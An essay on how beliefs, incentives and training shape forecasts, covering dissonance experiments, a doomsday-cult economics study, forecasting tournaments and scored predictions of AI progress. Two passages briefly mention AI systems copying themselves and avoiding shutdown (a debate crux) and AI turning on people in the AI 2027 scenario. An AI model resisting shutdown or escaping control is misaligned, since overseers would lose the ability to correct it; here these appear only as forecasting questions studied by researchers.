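| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but did not change their opinions (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). That interval excludes effects close to the earlier averages. Writing the arguments had a modest effect on opinions (d = 0.26).

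Why did writing shift opinions at all? Perhaps a clash between belief and conduct is enough, whether or not people chose it, which was Festinger's original idea. Or perhaps the students, after five minutes of thinking up reasons for higher fees, found some of the reasons good. Vaidis and colleagues point out that only the first explanation accounts for the writers' feeling of conflict. But students who felt the most conflict ended up the least favourable to the policy, which is awkward for a theory in which discomfort drives the change. (It may only mean that the firmest opponents hated the task most.)

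The defence of dissonance theory that Cindy Harmon-Jones co-wrote appeals to thousands of later experiments, but that appeal is less reassuring after this. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, 2024) answers critics of the replication and finds that small samples and a lack of open-science practices are pervasive in dissonance research. The replication does not refute the theory, because it tested only one design, but that design had the largest reported effects.

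For an AI safety organization, the effect that survived is probably the more relevant one. People who write arguments for a position move a little towards it, even when they are told to write them. In this case they moved half a point further than the comparison group on a nine-point scale, and still firmly opposed the policy. Years of such writing might or might not move someone much further. Any drift would be towards whatever position the employer holds, so staff who argue for short timelines, for example, would come to expect AI sooner.

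### Offering believers money after the end of the world

No prediction failed in any of these experiments. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) came closer by studying a group that believed a prediction with a specific date. Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, had calculated from the Bible that the saved would rise to heaven on May 21, 2011, and that everyone else would suffer on earth until God destroyed it that October. In an earlier book he had suggested September 1994 without claiming to be certain, but this time he said there was "no longer any question". His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the date. Anyone who believed him would expect money to be worthless after May 21.

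On two Sundays that May, the economists set up a table outside Camping's Bible study and offered people a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum in four weeks. Each participant looked at a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. If the choice counted, the economists drew a ball. They paid its amount four weeks later if the participant had circled it, and $5 on the spot if not. Participants could not gain by misstating a preference, because each answer mattered only if that ball was drawn. The economists offered the same choice to members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco, who also expected Christ's return but set no date for it.

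The 29 Adventists behaved much as people usually do in such experiments, asking for a median of $7 to wait. Of the 23 Camping followers, 22 asked for at least $500, and the other asked for $200.

These prices give an estimate of belief. Suppose that waiting four weeks reduces the value of money to 5/7 for everybody, as the Adventists' median implies. For a follower who is indifferent between $5 now and $500 later, 5 = (5/7) × p × 500, where p is the chance the follower gives to the world carrying on. So p is 0.014, and the follower is at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy.

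Because the followers chose in private, this is good evidence that their belief was sincere. The economists had told some participants that their choice had a 50% chance of counting and others that it had a 6% chance, to see whether a higher price weakened belief. They found no such effect, but with 23 people only a large one would have shown up. The sums were also modest. Accepting every amount above $5 was worth $79 on average if the choice counted, so even at the higher price, refusing cost about $37. A person with some doubts might pay that much to avoid betting against God. Several followers also told the researchers that they were making real financial decisions around the date, which is at least as persuasive.

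Augenblick and colleagues had promised anonymity, so they could not ask the 23 what they believed on May 22. Instead, they studied 1,538 messages posted on an online forum for believers in the month before and the month after the date. Two hours after the predicted moment, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the correct time was midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. Members kept settling on new times, mostly less than a day ahead, until Camping announced on May 23 that the judgment had come spiritually. Many followers conceded that the date or the visible signs might have been wrong but still believed in the judgment itself.

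The economists compare this with the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of science, in which researchers protect a central theory by giving up secondary assumptions. The comparison holds for the first two days, when forum members kept making claims that could be proven false, but not for the claim of an invisible judgment, which could not be. The forum is also a poor guide to how many people kept their faith, because those who had quietly stopped believing had little reason to post.

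The same offer would reveal little about most people who worry about AI. Someone who sees a 25% chance that money will be worthless by the payment date needs only $6.67 later to match $5 now, less than the $7 the Adventists wanted merely for waiting. The test can identify people who are almost certain that money will be worthless by then, but it can't easily distinguish a forecaster who spreads belief over many years from someone who is impatient.

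### Training, teams and top forecasters

The best evidence on how to improve forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. Five university groups competed to predict political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of that year. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, ran randomized experiments on its volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years, which covered 199 questions.

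In the first year the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups, which differed in training and in how people worked. People received either no training, 45 minutes on thinking through scenarios, or 45 minutes on probability, including overconfidence, averaging several estimates and checking how often similar events had happened before. Within each training option, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in online teams of up to 25. Both kinds of training improved accuracy. Seeing other people's forecasts also helped, and working in a team helped more.

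In the second year, the project kept the probability training and the teams. It also named its 60 best performers, about the top 2%, superforecasters and put them into five separate teams. The scores below use an older version of the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no". They range from 0 to 2, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Second-year group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
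|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Untrained people working alone did hardly better than a coin toss in the first week. Training cut their error by about 9% at that stage and 8% at the end. The advantage of working in a team grew as a question neared its close. Untrained teams had 17% less error than untrained individuals in the first week and 38% less in the last, and the pattern was the same in the first year. This fits Mellers and colleagues' explanation that team members shared news and discussed their reasons, since there is more news to share towards the end. The project also taught team members how to criticize each other constructively, so working together may not explain all of the benefit.

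Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, measured the training's effect in all four years of the tournament. The training never took more than an hour, and each year the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than untrained forecasters'. The yearly groups ranged from 97 to 205 people. These figures cover only forecasters who attempted more than 30 questions, so they could be biased if training affected who kept going, but an advantage in four successive years is hard to attribute to chance.

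In the fourth year, the project asked trained forecasters to tick which of ten principles they had used to justify a forecast. Forecasts that compared an event with a class of similar past events tended to score better. The principles about political knowledge, such as knowing the powerful people involved, had no association with scores as a group. Forecasters chose which principles to use on each question, so these findings are only correlations. They still give organizations some reason to question forecasts they trust mainly because their staff know the subject well.

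The superforecasters' results are the most impressive and the hardest to interpret. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate for two years in a row, which shows skill, since luck would have faded. But we can't tell how much the grouping added, because the project grouped all the top performers and left none working alone or in ordinary teams for comparison. They also worked much harder than everybody else, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in the regular teams. The company of other good forecasters may have inspired the effort, as Mellers and colleagues believe, but the flattering title may have done so instead, or they might have worked that hard anyway.

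One question on which the trained teams did badly was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly how often deadly confrontations had happened in a period of that length, and lowered the figure as weeks passed without one. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, where lower scores are better.

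One question is weak evidence against methods that won across 199 questions. But forecasters who rely on past frequencies will do badly when something unusual happens, and the scenario training warned against predicting too much change. That warning would have helped people forecasting AI in the 1960s, but anyone who followed it in the 2020s would probably have expected too little change.

### Appointed critics and real ones

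Team members share mistakes as well as news, so some organizations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured plan. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared appointed critics with people who really disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments in a passage adapted from her book. Each participant considered a compensation case and exchanged views with others, whose messages the experimenters had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some sessions a third, B, argued for a high figure. Some participants believed B meant it, while others knew the experimenter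 had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that people who faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view. In a follow-up, they measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. They also varied what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion, which could match the assigned position, contradict it or remain unknown. The genuine dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of the three advocates. Apparently the role itself weakens the effect of dissent, even when the advocate believes the assigned position, perhaps because listeners feel free to treat the exchange as a formality.

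Schwenk's result and Nemeth's are compatible, because he compared appointed critics with no critic and she compared appointed critics with real dissenters. Together they suggest that an organization whose staff all expect decisive AI within three years should employ somebody who expects it in twenty, rather than ask a colleague to pretend to. An organization of sceptics should likewise employ somebody who expects it soon. Dissenters may be hard to keep in a small nonprofit, though, because they have to face the same colleagues every day, which Nemeth's participants did not.

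Nemeth suggests a substitute in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She describes an investment company whose staff, once they have decided to buy a stock, must spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about them. She calls this a kind of clone of authentic dissent. The idea is sensible and easy to copy, but the evidence for it is an anecdote about one company, which is much weaker than the evidence from her experiments.

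### From three months to ten years

Questions in the IARPA tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, and the typical volunteer answered 48 of them in the first year and 65 in the second. That is enough to distinguish skill from luck and for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. A forecast that AI will match the best human researchers by 2030 yields only one result, and its author may have changed jobs by then. An organization can also make shorter-term forecasts, as the AI Futures Project did when it graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. But the tournament cannot show whether people who forecast well over three months also forecast well over ten years.

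For long-range questions, the first-week scores are a better guide than the overall results. In the first week, the advantage of teams was fairly small, and in the second year trained teams did no better than untrained ones. Answers of 100% were also least reliable early on. They were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. The questions were about the next few months, and the forecasters were volunteers who knew their answers would be scored.

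The volunteers' livelihoods did not depend on their answers either. The project paid each of them a flat $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy, and showed the best scores on a leader board, so they could look good only by being right. An employee who publishes an AI timeline also has to consider the donor who will read it and colleagues whose projects assume a particular date. Training could improve the employee's private forecast without changing the one the organization publishes. None of the forecasting or dissent experiments tested whether better private forecasts change what organizations publish, and dependence on a few donors would do the most damage at that step.

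The dissonance experiments are also hard to apply because their stakes were low. A student who spends five minutes on an essay about tuition gives up almost nothing. The effects of real sacrifice could be much larger than d = 0.26, but no ethics board would let a psychologist randomly assign people to abandon their careers. Participants in the Camping study had a great deal at stake, but the study could not randomly assign them to believe, and it lost track of them on the day the prediction failed.

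### A structured debate about AI risk

One study did put the long-range question to people who disagreed about it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose members include Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Specialists and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about the main dangers. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people from the two sides of the argument about AI for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work on a problem together instead of criticizing each other in separate papers.

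The participants read each other's arguments and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their estimates of the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group, all of them specialists, put that risk at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. Even one of the best cruxes they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty.

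The journalist Dylan Matthews drew the natural conclusion that missing information does not explain the disagreement, because weeks of reading and argument would then have moved people more. The institute traced much of it to general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so that AI was unlikely to destroy humanity within decades, while the worried group thought that AI could break the pattern. (Superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress on several questions, which counts against the assumption of slow change but says little about whether the change will be fatal.)

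The participants were not necessarily stubborn to keep their views, since people who have already heard the other side's best arguments have no reason to change their minds on hearing them again. But at least one of the two groups must be badly wrong about the probability, which should have troubled participants who regarded their opponents as equally careful. The study had no comparison group, so we cannot tell whether a different format would have worked better. It also had only 22 participants, whom the institute had chosen because they disagreed, so it provides little evidence about people with moderate views.

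The gap was much smaller over a longer period. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, highlights the finding that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The institute had asked about a broader set of harms, which included a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The disagreement about whether AI is dangerous therefore seems to be partly about timelines, although the broader definition of harm must account for some of the agreement.

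The cruxes may be more useful than the debate. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said such a demonstration would worry them in a way that theoretical arguments had not. The worried participants said they would relax somewhat if years of progress went by without one. Unlike Jensen's sect in Missoula, which prepared its excuses before the predicted date, both groups recorded in advance what would count against their views. Either side can still ignore the result, but anyone with a copy of the study will be able to see that it has done so.

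## Scored forecasts of AI progress

People have published AI forecasts with specific dates for more than seventy years, and many of those dates have passed. In the 2020s, forecasters mostly expected AI's abilities to arrive later than they did. The main exceptions are bold claims by company leaders, whose predicted dates were often too early, and forecasts of how quickly the public and governments would react.

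### The older record

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when AI would match human intelligence. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts', and to predictions that had already failed. A date twenty years off is close enough to attract interest but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to it, although it could also be an honest guess by someone with little evidence.

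Émile Torres has said that surveys of AI experts are no reason to panic because the experts "don't have a good track record", according to Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*. But their poor record is no reason for calm either, since experts who cannot predict when a breakthrough will come may guess too late as easily as too early.

The best-known forecast from inside AI safety now looks much too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. No such system existed, so she used biological quantities as guides, or "anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. She then projected when someone could afford that much computation as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms improved. Her median estimate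 was around 2050.

Critics later blamed Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Small differences in the halving time compound. Over a decade, the requirement falls by a factor of 16 if it halves every two and a half years, and by a factor of about 1,000 if it halves every year.

Scott Alexander thought this was just bad luck with one number, but a commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance. If Cotra had used a better figure for algorithmic progress, the commenter argued, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, so she had little choice. The commenter answered that Cotra's own later revision listed about five changes that brought her date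 forward, and that none was simply a higher figure for algorithmic progress.

That answer shows that Cotra could have reached an earlier date, but not that pressure stopped her. If pressure did play a part, it pushed a safety researcher towards a later, more conventional date, the opposite of what we would expect from the comparison with doomsday groups. The commenter also thought the report deserved harsher scrutiny than an independent one because Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder.

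In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing high school essays. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events and judged them "just right" overall. An Open Philanthropy analysis found that entrants in a cash-prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems.

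### Superforecasters and specialists

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which preceded the debate between worried and sceptical forecasters, ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons, disease and related subjects. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

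Four of those questions concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
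| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the experts expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2030, five years later than it did.

Superforecasters and specialists underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that pull carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

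Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a participant from the middle of the group to about the 84th percentile, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation. An AI safety organization could apply both checks with little effort by taking the median of its staff's private estimates and explaining any departure from the trend.

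Some participants thought the exercise had gone badly. One commented on Astral Codex Ten that he thought the organizers had counted him as a superforecaster, though he wasn't really one, and that only about a third of his group took part in the discussion. Another said that most of the people worried about AI had a shallow grasp of machine learning. These comments come from a few people who chose to post, but they make it harder to treat the forecasts as the best that superforecasters could do.

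### Dates from AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The date by which they see a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023 alone.

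*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "consistent shift toward earlier estimates" in such surveys. But the first survey it cites, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, put the 50% point around mid-century, so the date moved later before it moved earlier. Müller and Bostrom also asked different people than the later surveys did, so some of the movement may not reflect anyone changing their mind.

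The wording of the question affects forecasts even more. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. The results also depend on how analysts process the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each researcher supplies only three pairs of dates and probabilities, so an analyst has to fit a curve to each answer and decide how to combine the curves. An organization that cites "what experts think" can therefore often choose a date that suits it.

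The December 2024 survey produced the most striking miss. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". One question asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median date.

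The researchers whose median forecast was 2054 may still have given 2026 some probability, so we can't calculate how badly they did without the early part of their probability distribution. Forecasts for nearer dates are easier to score, and the Forecasting Research Institute has collected many of these every month from a panel it set up in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

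These experts expected a solution sooner than the researchers in the 2024 survey did, but their question was easier to satisfy because substantial help also counted. They also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least a 50% chance of a solution by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. He later put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at only 7%. The problem was solved before then, so his Brier score is (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. If the problem had stayed open until 2028, he would have scored 0.07², or about 0.005. Todd calls the forecast "woefully off".

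He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

The misses on the Olympiad, the Millennium problem and most mathematics benchmarks probably all happened because AI became good at mathematics unusually fast. Counting them as separate failures would exaggerate the evidence of a general bias. We need questions about other subjects to find out whether forecasters also underestimated AI there.

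### Forecasters who worry about AI

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own forecasts alongside other people's in October 2026. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are benchmarks of very difficult problems in mathematics and competitive programming, respectively. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

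| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

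Todd had expected AI systems to reach 97% on FrontierMath only in 2030, but he was still more optimistic about AI than most of the panel. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. His only forecast that may prove too high is that the leading companies' revenue will reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. He correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

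Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had accelerated in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because each is a doubling. Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect the second rise to reach only 12%. Todd says that his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. He could learn from these errors only because his questions resolved within months.

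Another group did surprisingly well on much the same subject. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. These views are common in AI safety. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the group's median forecasts with the results.

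| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
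| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, with one clear overestimate and two clear underestimates. The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey had given an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculated that growth of up to three times a year from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have brought revenue to at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

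Forecasts of public concern were an exception. People who follow AI closely expected the public to start worrying much sooner than it did. This mistake could cost a group that depends on public support more than a wrong benchmark forecast would, because the group might hire and plan around donations that arrive late.

A forecaster on Planned Obsolescence, a blog that Cotra started with the journalist Kelsey Piper, used everyday tasks instead. In January 2026 the forecaster chose two tasks in each of five categories, one that they thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that they put at about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by mid-August AI had finished a Pokémon game and got a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad. No AI had organized a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one could run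 a child's birthday party unaided.

The forecaster concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. That conclusion seems a little strong. The Pokémon and Olympiad tasks each had an 80% chance, so their completion by August was not very surprising. Better evidence comes from a harder task, writing a paper that a top mathematics journal could publish. The forecaster thought AI had achieved this "in spirit", because it had proved new results but perhaps could not explain them well enough. The forecaster also used two AI models for much of the scoring, and admitted choosing tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

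### Company leaders

Heads of AI companies have a reason to promise rapid progress because they need investors. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably interpreted this as a claim about Anthropic alone and found that it was still untrue after seven months.

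In September 2026, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous tracker of prominent forecasts, listed one hit and four misses among the forecasts it had settled. The hit was a forecast of Olympiad gold in 2025. All four misses predicted progress too early, including Amodei's claim about code and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

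Todd judges company leaders much less harshly than the Ledger does. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. The verdicts differ partly because the Ledger counts an event that arrives nine months late as a miss, while Todd would count it as a small error. The Ledger also selects "the loudest public predictions", and people who want attention rarely predict that something will take longer than most expect. Benchmark questions aren't selected this way, which may help explain why forecasts for the same two years can look like hype on one scorecard and too cautious on another.

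The sceptics' record is also mixed. *2025 in AI predictions* says Marcus, who dismissed Schmidt's forecast, correctly predicted that in 2025 no single AI system would manage more than four tasks from a list of difficult ones.

Anthropic's most important forecast is still unresolved. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's definition of these systems, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

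### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 sketch of AI's future, which helped him get his job at OpenAI, placed some developments too late and others too early. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that had not appeared by 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten.

*AI 2027*, which he and his colleagues published in April 2025, is far more detailed. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, pass human ability around the middle of the year, and reach superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and the two countries cut corners on safety as they race. AI then automates most of the economy by about 2029. If its goals conflict with human ones, it could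 turn on people as early as 2030. If its makers keep it under control, power passes to a small group of company owners and officials.

Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower, so we should expect events to lag behind it somewhat. A lag does not by itself mean that the team's probabilities were wrong.

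In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means that the quantity moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. Combining the categories of predictions gave a pace of roughly 0.65.

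The scenario's burst of AI-driven progress begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, the burst would begin after about 32 months (21 / 0.65), in December 2027, and end after about 51 months, in mid-2029.

Later evidence raised the estimated pace to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. At 75%, the 21 months become 28 and the burst begins in August 2027. At 90%, it begins in March 2027.

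The calculation assumes that everything keeps moving at the same fraction of the predicted speed, but even in February the team did not believe it would. It expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would have delayed the burst to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimates that AI's own contribution to the speed of progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

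Lifland and colleagues reported that AI's effect on the speed of research was one of the measures furthest behind in August, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how large that effect was when the scenario began. Such a large change in three months probably reflects both better measurement and faster AI.

Several social and political predictions did badly. The team's biggest numerical error was in its forecast of public attention to AI. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the leading American company protects itself against organized cybercriminals. The team found that neither had happened.

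The team graded its own forecasts and had a lot of discretion in how to do it. In February, combining categories gave a pace between 58% and 66%, while averaging individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team thought the first method was better and used it, which made its scenario look less accurate. In August it removed old predictions, particularly the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. That is defensible for measuring current speed, but SWE-bench had been among the slowest, so the removal probably helped raise the result.

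The time horizon forecast is the clearest example of how a score can depend on which version of a prediction is used. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the team's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, which contained an error. A reader in April 2025 would have seen the graph, so 0.66 seems the fairer score for what the team told the public.

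The team disclosed both numbers and published a spreadsheet of its gradings. A reader pointed out on the AI Futures Project blog that the public was getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies had them, whereas in the scenario more of the progress happened out of public view. The team accepted the point and apologized for having forgotten it. Few organizations correct themselves this openly, though an outside grader would be more convincing.

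### Accuracy and the risk of catastrophe

The 2022 tournament gives little support for trusting the people who forecast AI's progress best when they also estimate its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. Only 38 questions had resolved, many of them unrelated to AI, so the analysis could have missed a modest link.

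In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform all human workers by 2030 were also about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. One reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland expects rapid benchmark progress to lead fairly soon to AI that can do most intellectual work, while Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks this will take decades.

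Forecasts of catastrophe are also almost impossible to score meaningfully. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year and another gives 0.1%. In a year without one, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, both nearly perfect. Even decades without a catastrophe would barely separate their scores, although one estimate is ten times the other.

Forecasters can instead be scored on intermediate events, such as new evidence that AI has dangerous abilities. The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that in 2025 OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or similar weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Many had doubted that AI could meaningfully help non-experts. The rating is better evidence about danger than a mathematics score, but it doesn't show whether anyone will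 use the ability or whether defences will hold.

Broad scenarios are harder to score than single events. The panel's organizers reported in 2025 that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* argued that the organizers had misreported the answers. If readers can already dispute what the 23% refers to, they will probably also dispute in 2030 whether the scenario happened.

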